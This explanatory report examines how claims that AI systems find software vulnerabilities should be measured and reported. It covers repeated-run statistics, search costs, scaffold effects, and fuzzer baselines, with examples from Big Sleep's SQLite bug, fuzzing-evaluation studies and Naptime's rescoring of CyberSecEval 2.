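# Reporting effort and baselines when AI systems are said to find software vulnerabilities

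## What is being claimed when an AI system finds a vulnerability

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files or taking over the machine. People have looked for these flaws for decades by reading code and running automated tools on it. Since about 2024, they have also used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In 2024, Google reported that its agent Big Sleep had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

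*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey with authors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also found that entries in the CVE List, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, were running at 2.3 times their 2025 level in 2026. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the entries in any quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, so either AI explains a small part of the rise or many people who use it do not say so.

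An announcement that an AI system found a bug describes the last step of a longer process, in which people chose the software, built tools around the model, paid for some number of attempts and set the failures aside. Two announcements can use the same wording for very different processes, and the process determines what each one is evidence for.

### How a search proceeds

A search starts with the choice of a target, usually made by a person. Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems on a scale of autonomy from A0 to A5, and only A5 covers systems that pick their own targets. At A4, a system completes the task on a given target without human intervention, and having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the rating. A search "without human intervention" in this sense may therefore have had people choose the program and throw out the bad reports.

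The next step is to narrow down the code. A browser or an operating system has millions of lines, far more than a model can usefully read at once, so something has to choose which part the model looks at. Often the scaffold does this. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and manages its context. One scaffold may give the model a single file at a time, while another lets it browse. People can also narrow the search by telling the system where the bug is or what kind of bug to look for. A test is informed if the system gets such a hint and blind if it gets only the code.

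The model then forms a hypothesis, for example that a length field comes from the network unchecked and that a large value would make the program write past the end of a buffer. The model's own skill matters most at this step. Testing the hypothesis means building the program, constructing an input and watching what happens. This works much better with an oracle, an automatic check of whether a reported bug is real. A common oracle is a memory-error detector, which halts the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not.

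This loop of guessing and testing uses compute, and its results depend a good deal on the quality of the feedback. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write inputs that would make real C and C++ programs run a chosen branch of their code, which is one part of finding bugs. Across seven configurations of model and scaffold, the average pass rate was 19.3% when the agents had only the source code and 36.4% when they also had a tool that showed how close they were getting.

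A crash is only a candidate vulnerability until it has been through triage, in which people check reports to decide which are real, new and serious. This can take more human time than all the earlier steps combined. Some reports are false positives, which describe a vulnerability that does not exist, and others are duplicates, since one defect can crash a program in several ways. Lbath and colleagues give shares of confirmed reports ranging from about 5% at curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library.

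The finder reports the remaining findings to the maintainer, who commonly has 90 days to release a fix before the details become public. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the maintainer did not know of it when the finder discovered it.

All of this is vulnerability discovery. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, is a separate task, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but that its ability to turn them into working attacks concerned them more.

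Elicitation is everything people do to get a model to perform a task well, including prompts, tools, the scaffold, retries and further training. Elicitation effort is the compute, money, engineering time and expert knowledge they put into it.

### Four claims that sound alike

When a company announces that its model found a vulnerability in a well-known program, a reader may conclude that the system found this bug, that the model can find such bugs reliably, that it does so better than an earlier model, or that it does so better than existing tools or people. Each conclusion requires different evidence.

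The easiest of these claims to establish is that a system found a particular bug, because one success is enough. The evidence should include a demonstration that others can repeat and preferably confirmation from someone other than the system's developer. Lbath and colleagues rank the developer's own word lowest, reports with checkable details such as a named advisory higher, and independent confirmation highest. The evidence should also include an account of any hints the system was given and some assurance that the model had not seen the bug or its fix in training, a problem called contamination.

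Even then, the whole system produced the finding, and the model may have contributed little. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) searched a small C program with nine planted vulnerabilities, using a tiny language model inside a pipeline of pattern matching, hand-made test inputs and a memory-error detector. The pipeline recovered all nine. With the hand-made parts switched off, the same model triggered none of them, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. The researchers had tuned the pipeline against these same bugs, so, as they acknowledge, the result predicts nothing about other software. But the tuning does not explain away the gap between the two set-ups, and a headline crediting the model with nine bugs would have been wrong about nearly all of them. An early version of the pipeline also scored 100% because it was reading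 the names of the flaws from comments in the source code.

### Reliability and the arithmetic of repeated runs

A run is one attempt by the system, from first prompt to final answer. Language models do not give the same output every time, and small differences grow over a long chain of steps, so two runs with identical settings may produce quite different results. A claim that a model finds a bug reliably is therefore a claim about the fraction of runs that succeed.

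Call that fraction *p*. If the runs are independent and all alike, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call this quantity pass@k, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives it the same way. The first success takes 1/*p* runs on average, counting the successful run, so its expected cost is the cost per run divided by *p*.

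Take an invented example in which each run costs $20 and finds the bug 2% of the time.

| Runs | Chance of at least one success | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $20 |
| 35 | 51% | $700 |
| 50 | 64% | $1,000 |
| 114 | 90% | $2,280 |
| 228 | 99% | $4,560 |

The hindsight cost of finding a bug is the cost of only the run that succeeded, which nobody could have picked out in advance. The search cost is the cost of all the runs in the campaign, including the failures. If each run costs $20 and has a 2% chance of finding the bug, the hindsight cost is $20, but the expected search cost is $20 / 0.02 = $1,000. A team that budgets exactly $1,000 still has about a 36% chance of finding nothing, and a 90% chance of finding the bug requires a budget of $2,280. The distinction matters for a researcher's hundred runs of OpenAI's model o3 on Linux kernel code, and for the costs that Anthropic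 published for its search of the operating system OpenBSD.

In practice nobody knows *p*, and a single success leaves the expected cost of another very uncertain, even when the failures are counted honestly. If a team had one success in 50 runs, the obvious estimate of *p* would be 2%, but a standard 95% confidence interval goes from about 0.05% to about 10.6%. The expected cost of a success could then be anywhere between roughly $190 and $40,000.

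There is a subtler trap in putting an estimated *p* into the formula. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that this gives an answer that is too low on average, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows the bias in simulations. The usual remedy, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, is to make *n* runs, count the *c* successes, and compute

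1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of *k* runs that contain no success. With one success in 50 runs, the estimate for a batch of ten is 20%, where the plain formula gives 18.3%. That is a small correction, but the method has a hard limit: *Pass@K Policy Optimization* shows that an unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least *k* runs. Ten runs cannot tell anyone without further assumptions how often a hundred would succeed.

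All of this assumes that the runs are alike, which is often untrue in a real search. For example, a scaffold might give each run a different file out of 500, where only one file contains a bug and a run on that file would find it 40% of the time. At $20 a run, a full pass costs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of success, while someone who already knew the right file would expect to spend $50 to find the bug. When runs differ, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of each run's chance of failure. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) uses this formula for a batch containing one run from each of several agents. The formula fails if runs share notes about what earlier runs found, because they are then no longer independent.

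Averaging success rates over bugs causes a larger error. Suppose that, in each run, a model has a 20% chance of finding each bug in half of a set and no chance of finding the rest. Its average success rate is 10%. Applying the formula to that average gives 99.5% of the bugs found after 50 runs, but the actual share would be half.

More runs also bring more false positives. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, ran several AI systems for security testing three times each on three deliberately flawed applications. Strix, an open-source scaffold running Claude Sonnet, nearly doubled its recall (the share of known bugs that a system finds) when its three runs were pooled, and it stayed fairly precise. PentAGI, another scaffold running the same model, produced so many false reports that one of its overall scores for the pooled runs fell below its single-run average.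 A claim of reliability should therefore include the number of runs, the number of successes and the volume of reports that people had to review. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether systems can rediscover vulnerabilities that AI had already found, recommends reporting the review volume alongside results accumulated over repeated runs. Automated triage accounted for most of that study's spending on model use.

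Few studies have good numbers here because running the models is expensive. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) reports a single run for each configuration and gives the price of the models as the reason. With 70 test cases, a single run is enough to show an average effect across the set, but it provides very little information about the success rate on any one case.

### Better than an earlier model

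Claiming that a new model is better than an old one requires the old model's results. The old model may not have found the bug because nobody asked it to, or asked only a few times. A model that succeeds in 2% of runs will fail ten times in a row about 82% of the time. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

The comparison also needs a matched budget, meaning the same limit on money, tokens or time for everything compared. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.) *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same three million output tokens per target and no hint about where the bugs were. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 22 new bugs in its second million tokens and 43 in its third, while xAI's Grok 4.7 found only one in its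 third. With a limit of two million tokens, the gap between the two would have looked much smaller.

The unit used to measure the budget also matters. With the same token budget as Grok, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found bugs with a higher estimated value, $68,000 against $57,500, at a twentieth of the cost. Giving the two models equal dollar budgets would have been a different comparison.

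The scaffold has to stay fixed as well, or at least each model needs one that suits it. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0% of the tasks in the Claude Code scaffold and 3.7% in the Terminus 2 scaffold. That is a bigger difference than most people would expect between successive generations of a model. When an announcement pairs a new model with a new scaffold, readers cannot tell which of them produced the improvement.

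Contamination tends to favor newer models in these comparisons, because their training data is usually more recent and so more likely to include the answers to a test built from old bugs. Kim and colleagues compared the dates of public fixes for bugs in their targets with each model's training cutoff or release date. At most 27 of 248 findings, or 11%, could have come from prior exposure.

### Better than existing tools or people

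A finding's baseline is the result of another model, tool or person with which it is compared. For tools, the natural baseline is usually a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzers have been running on much important software for years, but a bug they missed may still be one they could find with a different setup. A fuzzer tests only the parts of a program that someone has connected it to, and it detects only the kinds of failure that its oracle checks for. A fair comparison therefore needs a fuzzer that somebody has set up properly for the code and given comparable resources.

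In one test by Shi and colleagues, agents started from the collection of inputs a fuzzer had built up over 72 hours. In 12-hour runs, five models found 13 distinct confirmed bugs between them. So the agents could add to three days of fuzzing. To conclude that they are better than fuzzing, one would want to see what the fuzzer finds with another 12 hours, or with the money spent on the models.

Comparisons with people tend to be even less precise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collected accounts from companies that had worked with Mythos Preview. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, credited frontier models with "the equivalent of a full year's worth of penetration testing effort" in under three weeks. Penetration testing is the practice of hiring experts to break into one's own systems.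 These companies are informed customers, so their opinions are some evidence of what the models can do. But to treat the Palo Alto Networks comparison as a measurement, readers would need to know how many testers the year assumes, what the three weeks cost, how much staff time they took, and what human experts would have found in the same code over the same period.

### Why nobody knows how many bugs were missed

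A system's recall is the share of a program's bugs that it finds. Nobody can calculate recall for real software, because nobody knows how many bugs the software contains. A program in which no one has found a new vulnerability for a year may contain none, or it may contain fifty that no one has thought to look for.

For this reason Lbath and colleagues score systems on precision, the share of delivered results that prove correct. This is sensible, but precision does not measure what a system misses, so a system that reports one genuine bug and overlooks a thousand has perfect precision.

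Recall can be measured only against a list of known bugs, which in practice means planted or historical ones. Every planted bug is known, but Shi and colleagues point out that planted bugs rarely have the depth and awkwardness of real ones. Historical bugs are real, but they may be in the training data, and an agent that finds a different, genuine vulnerability gets no credit. *HoF-Bench* classes findings that match nothing on its list as unverified rather than false. The systems it tested were also given the files that contained the known bugs, so their recall reflects an already narrowed search.

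One of the three applications used by Conde and colleagues shows how a list of known vulnerabilities can be incomplete. It came from a set of test challenges modeled on hacking contests, where a system normally passes or fails by whether it obtains a hidden flag. When security researchers examined the application as they would a client's system, they listed 20 vulnerabilities. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review the findings that match nothing on the list and add the real ones. These additions can lower a system's recall even when its own findings haven't changed. A system that found 30 of 60 known bugs has a recall of 50%, but if another system then finds 20 more, the first system's recall drops to 37.5%.

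## Fuzzers as the baseline for Big Sleep's SQLite bug

SQLite is a widely used open-source database engine that fuzzers have tested for years. Google's OSS-Fuzz service covers it, and SQLite's developers have their own test tools. In early October 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, found a memory-safety flaw that none of these had caught. Google Project Zero (2024), a team that looks for zero-days, described the discovery around the start of November in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The researchers then tried to find the same bug with a fuzzer, which is a good test of how much a fuzzer baseline can prove.

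### What Big Sleep had to go on

To direct Big Sleep's search, the researchers collected a number of recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent the developers' description of a change and the lines it altered, and asked it to look through the current code for related problems that might remain. Security researchers call this variant analysis. Project Zero chose it because it gives the model a concrete theory to start from, that a bug in one place probably means there is a similar one somewhere else. The team also thought it suited the models of the time better than open-ended searching.

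In the successful run, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, the starting change was only a loose hint because it was large and distantly connected to the bug. The agent began with a theory about how SQLite plans queries and tried a test that failed because it needed a missing module. It then switched to generate_series, a built-in extension that produces sequences of numbers. The new test crashed the program, though the bug was slightly different from the one the agent had been looking for. The agent's explanation of the cause, vague at first, became clear after the crash.

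The agent had other help too. Gemini already had a good knowledge of SQLite, and it often went straight to generate_series without looking up which extensions existed. The researchers had also compiled SQLite with debug assertions, which are checks that halt the program when something happens that never should. One of the assertions covered exactly the faulty condition, so the agent had an oracle for this bug.

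The bug occurred because the extension's code treated −1, a special value that stands for a table's row number, as an ordinary column position, and so wrote outside an array. Project Zero's bug report, reposted by the vulnerability database Vulners, calls the impact limited because the extension is on by default only in SQLite's command-line program, not in the library that other software uses. According to SQLite's log entry for the fix, dated 9 October 2024, the problem came from an earlier change in the same extension. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release.

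The Big Sleep post is good evidence for the modest claim that an AI system found a particular bug. The maintainers confirmed the bug by fixing it on the day they received the report, and contamination is unlikely because nobody had reported it before. But the post describes one successful run, mentions others in passing, and does not give the number of runs, the tokens or the cost, so nobody outside Google can work out the search cost, or even the hindsight cost.

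### Why fuzzers had missed it

A modern fuzzer such as AFL, which Project Zero used, starts from example inputs called seeds, changes them at random, and runs the program on the results. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. This feedback, called coverage, lets a fuzzer reach code deeper in a program without information about what the program does.

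The fuzzers already running on SQLite could not have found this bug. OSS-Fuzz used a build without generate_series, and another fuzzing program contained a version of the faulty function from before the bug was introduced. SQLite's developers had published a setup for fuzzing the command-line program, where the bug was, but Project Zero found little sign that anyone used it. Because the faulty code was too new to have been in a release, SQLite's long history of fuzzing is weak evidence of how hard the bug was to find.

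The team ran AFL on the command-line program, following SQLite's own instructions. They first checked that the seeds contained the two keywords an input needs to trigger the bug. AFL did not find it in 150 CPU-hours, which is about six days on one processor core or an hour and a half on a server with 100 cores. The team then made the task easier, for instance by adding the keywords to the list of words AFL inserts into its inputs. They concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started with an example very close to the crashing input. Coverage was a poor guide to this bug, so AFL had little indication that it was getting closer.

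The people who set up the test knew which bug the fuzzer had to find, which helped the fuzzer. But the test also favored the agent, because the team chose this bug because the agent had found it, so the agent was certain to score one out of one. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same code, with no hints about where to look, and count the distinct bugs each found. The post does not mention whether AFL found anything else in its 150 CPU-hours.

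Project Zero did not claim that Big Sleep was better than fuzzing. It acknowledged that AFL is a poor fit for a text language like SQL, since most randomly altered queries are invalid and SQLite rejects them immediately. It also wrote that, for now, a fuzzer built for the particular program would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as Big Sleep. For SQLite, such a fuzzer might generate queries from SQL's grammar, so that most of them get past the initial validity check.

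The post also concludes that AFL seems to have reached "a natural saturation point" on SQLite. This may well be right, because AFL found many SQLite bugs in 2015 and developers have had years to fix what it finds. But if so, almost any new method would have an advantage on SQLite, because AFL has already found the bugs it is good at finding. A new tool would be worth running there even if it were no better than AFL in general.

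Google has since announced more Big Sleep discoveries. As of April 2026, Project Zero's index of blog posts listed no later post with Big Sleep in the title.

### How much a miss depends on the budget

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how a fuzzer's results grow with its resources, using more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that a fuzzer with twice the machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that each additional bug takes a multiple of the machines needed for the one before. A company that needs 100 times its usual machines to find five new bugs should expect to need another hundredfold increase to find five more.

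Their explanation starts from a formula like the one for repeated runs of a model, with inputs in place of runs. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of different bugs after *n* inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A program typically has a few bugs that many inputs trigger and others that almost no inputs trigger. The fuzzer finds the easy ones early, then spends most of its time hitting them again. Finding a bug that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many inputs.

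In this invented example, three bugs take a fuzzer an average of 50, 500 and 5,000 CPU-hours to find, assuming that the chance of finding each one stays the same from hour to hour.

| Budget in CPU-hours | Chance of finding the 50-hour bug | The 500-hour bug | The 5,000-hour bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,500 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 15,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

Each tenfold increase in the budget puts roughly one more bug within reach. The table also gives a rough way to interpret Project Zero's test. If a fuzzer finds nothing in 150 CPU-hours, we can conclude at the usual 95% confidence level that it needs more than 50 CPU-hours on average to find the bug. The test cannot distinguish an average of 100 CPU-hours from one of 100,000. A longer test would have been simple to run because the bug was already known, and finding a known bug ten times faster takes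 ten times as many machines, not exponentially more.

Böhme and Falk rescaled the time in recordings of ordinary fuzzing campaigns rather than running hundreds of machines together, assuming that twice the machines do exactly twice the work. Their finding about known bugs follows directly from that assumption. The finding about new bugs is more informative because it also depends on how discoveries actually slowed over time, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted those data closely. Their vulnerability counts, though, came only from a benchmark of 25 programs with known flaws. Real machines also lose time coordinating, so finding new bugs would take even more machines than they estimated.

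The law also assumes that the fuzzer and its setup stay the same. A better setup changes the probabilities. The fuzzer cannot trigger the SQLite bug if generate_series is left out, no matter how many machines it runs on, but a few minutes might be enough if it starts from a seed that nearly triggers the bug. A failed run therefore shows only that the fuzzer missed the bug with that setup and budget.

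### Trials, run length, seeds and counting

Chance also affects fuzzing results. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found problems with the experiments in every one. To see whether these problems mattered in practice, they used more than 50,000 CPU-hours to compare AFL with AFLFast, a fuzzer derived from it, on five programs.

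Seventeen of the papers did not say how many trials they had run, and Klees and colleagues assumed they had run one. On nm, a tool for inspecting compiled programs, one AFL run produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run produced about 800. Those two runs alone would favor AFL, but over 30 runs each, AFLFast had the higher median, with about 1,250 crashing inputs compared with about 400 for AFL.

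Even 30 trials do not always show which of two fuzzers finds more crashes. On the image converter gif2png, AFLFast found a median of 51 crashes and AFL a median of 39, but the difference could have been chance. Klees and colleagues recommend a statistical test such as the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the results from both fuzzers together and checks whether one fuzzer's results rank higher than chance would explain.

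Which fuzzer performs better can depend on how long they run. With one set of seeds on nm, AFLFast had a median of four crashes after six hours and AFL had none, but after 24 hours AFL was ahead, 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant. Klees and colleagues recommend runs of at least 24 hours and a graph of results over time.

Seeds made an even larger difference. Starting from an empty file, AFLFast found 1,239 crashes on nm and AFL found 448. Starting from one small valid file, they found 24 and 23. On FFmpeg, a video-processing program, AFL with its coverage feedback turned off found no crashes from an empty file and 5,000 from a valid one, far more than either normal fuzzer found from that valid file. A researcher could have made these fuzzers look much better or worse through the choice of seed, perhaps without meaning to. The paper recommends trying several sets of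 seeds, including an empty file, and publishing them.

All these figures count crashing inputs, which are not the same as bugs. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a small programming tool, and that AFL had classed as unique. They ran each input on 812 later versions of the program to see which fix stopped which crash. Nine fixes stopped nearly all the crashes. Grouping crashes by the functions that were active at the time, another common method, gave 595 groups for the same nine bugs, and about 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug. AFLFast produced significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL, but its lead in bugs found could have been due to chance.

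Every run on cxxfilt found the same three of the nine bugs, and none found more than five of the other six. So a bug that one AFL run misses may well turn up in the next, and failing to rediscover a bug means much more after ten trials than after one.

### What researchers did with the advice

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* became the standard reference on the subject, but the field was slow to change. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), another study of how to compare fuzzers, found that none of the evaluations it surveyed used 30 trials. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers, drawn at random from the 289 that leading conferences published on fuzzing between 2018 and 2023.

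Most papers used long enough runs, with only 27% using runs shorter than 23 hours. But 55% had fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment, and 63% used no statistical test. Another 15% used the Mann-Whitney test with five trials or fewer, where it has little power. With three trials per fuzzer, the test cannot show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Six ranked results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these one group takes the top three places, so even a perfect separation would happen by chance 10% of the time.

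Baselines were also often weak. About 23% of the papers left out a relevant competing fuzzer or the fuzzer they had built on. Half did not disclose their seeds, and a quarter did not say how many processor cores they used. Eight papers divided computing resources unfairly, four of them by giving the new fuzzer preparation time that did not count toward its limit. Schloegel and colleagues did not check for unequal manual work, such as tuning the new fuzzer carefully while leaving the old one on default settings. This gap matters for AI systems because they usually involve a lot of manual work.

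They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any. They chose these papers partly because something in the evaluations caught their attention, so the eight failures can't be used to estimate how often fuzzing papers fail, and are more useful as examples of what can go wrong.

The baseline was at fault in several cases. FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, reportedly covered up to 33% more code than Fuzzilli. In the reproduction it covered 2 to 12% less, possibly because the original comparison used an outdated Fuzzilli. For one target, PolyFuzz came with 58 seed files and its competitor got 39. PolyFuzz's seeds reached more than three times as much code as the competitor's before any fuzzing began. Its developers said they had given all the fuzzers the same seeds in the original experiments. The central idea of DARWIN, a prize-winning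 paper, was to learn which kinds of random change work best on a program. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the learning with random choice and saw no significant difference.

Other problems came from the measurements. FishFuzz's lead in coverage on one program shrank from 8.4% to 1.7% when all the fuzzers were measured on a neutral build. MemLock, which looks for bugs that exhaust a program's memory, found the claimed crashes in one target only when the target had an artificially low memory limit, and its paper had not mentioned that limit. MemLock also produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL on three targets, but it found three bugs across those targets while AFL found four.

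The reproduction study also shows why counts of real-world discoveries need caution. Of 339 CVE entries that 35 of the papers claimed, maintainers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%, some of them in projects abandoned years before. Another 11% were invalid, and most of the rest were still confidential. Browser developers had rejected all seven vulnerabilities that the SoFi paper claimed in modern browser engines, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

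### What a fuzzer baseline should state

When someone says that a fuzzer missed a bug that an AI system found, a reader needs at least six facts about the fuzzer. This section checks Project Zero's test against them.

| Fact | Project Zero's AFL test |
|---|---|
| Entry point: the part of the software that received the inputs | SQLite's command-line program, as for the agent |
| Enabled features | generate_series, on by default in that program; the post mentions debug assertions only for the agent's build |
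| Seeds | A collection containing the two necessary keywords, with no further description |
| CPU-hours | 150, and an unstated amount after the team made the task easier |
| Trials | Not stated |
| Who tuned it | The Big Sleep team, who knew the bug |

The entry point and the features come first because they decide whether the fuzzer could have found the bug. They include the oracle because, if the agent's program halts on a failed assertion and the fuzzer's does not, some inputs will count as successes for the agent but go unnoticed in the fuzzing run. The seeds, CPU-hours and trials show how much effort went into the fuzzing. The last item matters because specialists can often get much more out of a tool than newcomers. Ideally, the fuzzer should be set up by someone who wants it to outperform the agent.

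The AI system should be described in the same way, including the hints it was given, the build it used, its runs and its cost. Project Zero's account of the fuzzer is fairly complete by the standards of the field, and its largest gap is in what it reports about the agent. The same six facts would help readers judge Anthropic's later statement about a bug in FFmpeg that fuzzing had missed.

### Whether CPU-hours and tokens can be compared

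Fuzzers use CPU-hours and agents use tokens, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. A CPU-hour allows a huge number of quick random attempts, while a million tokens allow some amount of reading and reasoning. This difference does not necessarily make a matched budget impossible.

But both cost money. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost of fuzzing into a cost per round of inputs, a cost per bug handled, and a one-time setup cost, with staff time included. An AI agent's cost can be divided the same way, into the cost of each run, of triaging its reports, and of building the scaffold.

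The fuzzer's budget can be far smaller than the agent's. If a CPU-hour costs five cents, Project Zero's 150 CPU-hours would come to $7.50. If an agent's search cost $1,000, the same budget would buy 20,000 CPU-hours of fuzzing, more than 130 times what the team used. On the assumptions of the earlier example, that would be enough to find even the 5,000-hour bug 98% of the time. These prices are invented, and Big Sleep's real costs are unknown, but the example shows why a fuzzing time reported without the agent's cost is weak evidence that the agent outperforms a fuzzer.

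Spending the whole sum on machines might also be a mistake. If coverage doesn't help guide the fuzzer toward a bug, 20,000 CPU-hours could be wasted, while a few days of an engineer's time might produce a fuzzer that generates valid SQL and finds the bug overnight. Under a fair budget, people who know fuzzing would decide how to divide the money.

Money is an imperfect unit for measuring effort because token prices change quickly and a company running its own model may pay much less than its customers do. Much of SQLite's fuzzing setup already exists, and the agent's scaffold may too, so a report has to specify whether its total includes the cost of building them. Publishing the tokens, CPU-hours and staff hours along with the dollar total lets others recalculate the cost at their own prices.

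Elapsed time is another option, and it may be the one that matters to a maintainer facing a release deadline. It is only meaningful if the hardware is fixed, since a fuzzer on 100 machines can do in under two hours what one machine would need a week to do, and a company can run many copies of an agent at once.

Comparing tools at a single budget can mislead, whatever the unit. AFLFast was ahead of AFL on nm at six hours but behind at 24, and the ranking of an agent and a fuzzer could easily reverse between $10 and $1,000. A graph of distinct bugs found against money spent, with several trials of each tool, would show where the ranking changes.

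## Model and scaffold separated, from Naptime to the 2026 harness studies

Big Sleep's predecessor, Naptime, came out of a disagreement about how to test models. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that included small, computer-generated C++ programs with memory-safety flaws. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model scored 0.05 on the buffer-overflow tests and 0.24 on the advanced memory corruption tests. Meta concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defense. That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, reported scores of 1.00 and 0.76 with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had also tested.

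The models are long out of date, but the results are still useful because Glazunov and Brand varied the model, the scaffold and the number of runs separately.

### What Naptime changed

Meta's procedure gave the model a program's source code and required it to reply immediately with an input that would trigger the flaw. The model could not write out any reasoning or run the program. Glazunov and Brand objected that security researchers work by forming a guess, testing it and correcting it.

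Naptime gave the model room to reason and four tools. The model could look up functions and the places that used them in a code browser, and do calculations and build complicated inputs in a Python interpreter. It could run the program in a debugger and inspect values at chosen points, and use a reporter to submit an answer or give up. A separate controller then automatically checked whether the answer worked. Each run could take up to 16 steps. The researchers also started many independent runs, because they had found that models were inefficient at exploring several hypotheses within a single run.

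On the buffer-overflow tests, a model had to make a program print a score that normal use could not produce, so they involve some exploitation as well as discovery. The table shows average scores, counting only the best result from each set of runs.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 run | Meta's prompt, 20 runs | Naptime, 1 run | Naptime, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
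| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, most of the gain came from the scaffold. Making 20 attempts with Meta's prompt instead of one raised its score from 0.02 to 0.20, while a single Naptime run scored 0.71. The 20-attempt score is the fairest comparison because a Naptime run could involve 16 calls to the model. More attempts with Meta's prompt would probably not have matched Naptime's score, because all the successes with that prompt earned only half credit. Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at about 0.50.

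But the same scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.19 without it and 0.21 with it over 20 runs. The two GPT models, which look equally weak with Meta's prompt, score far apart in Naptime. Smaller models had trouble completing a long series of tool calls without a mistake. They also did poorly partly because the prompt didn't include the fact that the program had a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 runs rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

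### The memory-corruption score

The rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on advanced memory corruption is harder to interpret. None of the models in Naptime's results had earlier scored 0.24, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand also changed the test by adding AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector. Faulty memory access does not always crash a program, so with the detector, models got credit for some inputs that had previously counted as failures.

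They then noticed that many of the programs had an easy crash that Meta had not intended, and reran the tests without it. GPT-4 Turbo's results were as follows:

| Set-up | Original tests | Corrected tests |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 run | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt with the detector, 1 run | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt with the detector, 20 runs | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 run | 0.36 | 0.32 |
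| Naptime, 20 runs | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On the original tests, the detector doubled the score without a scaffold or repeated runs. On the corrected tests, one Naptime run did no better than 20 attempts with Meta's prompt. Naptime did better only when runs were repeated, because it kept finding new solutions after attempts with Meta's prompt had stopped producing them. Correcting the tests also changed which model came first, with Gemini 1.5 Pro scoring 0.58 over 20 Naptime runs.

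On the original tests, raising the step limit from 16 to 32 also increased Gemini 1.5 Pro's score over 20 runs from 0.60 to 0.76, matching GPT-4 Turbo's headline result.

Glazunov and Brand did not think Naptime was ready to help security researchers much in their daily work. Each test program was small and certain to contain a bug, while much of real security research is working out where to look.

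### The 2026 dispute over scaffolds

Naptime compared a scaffold with almost no scaffold. By 2026 there were many capable scaffolds, and researchers disagreed about how much the choice among them matters. Most of their evidence comes from general programming. Epoch AI noted in June 2026 that the best models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

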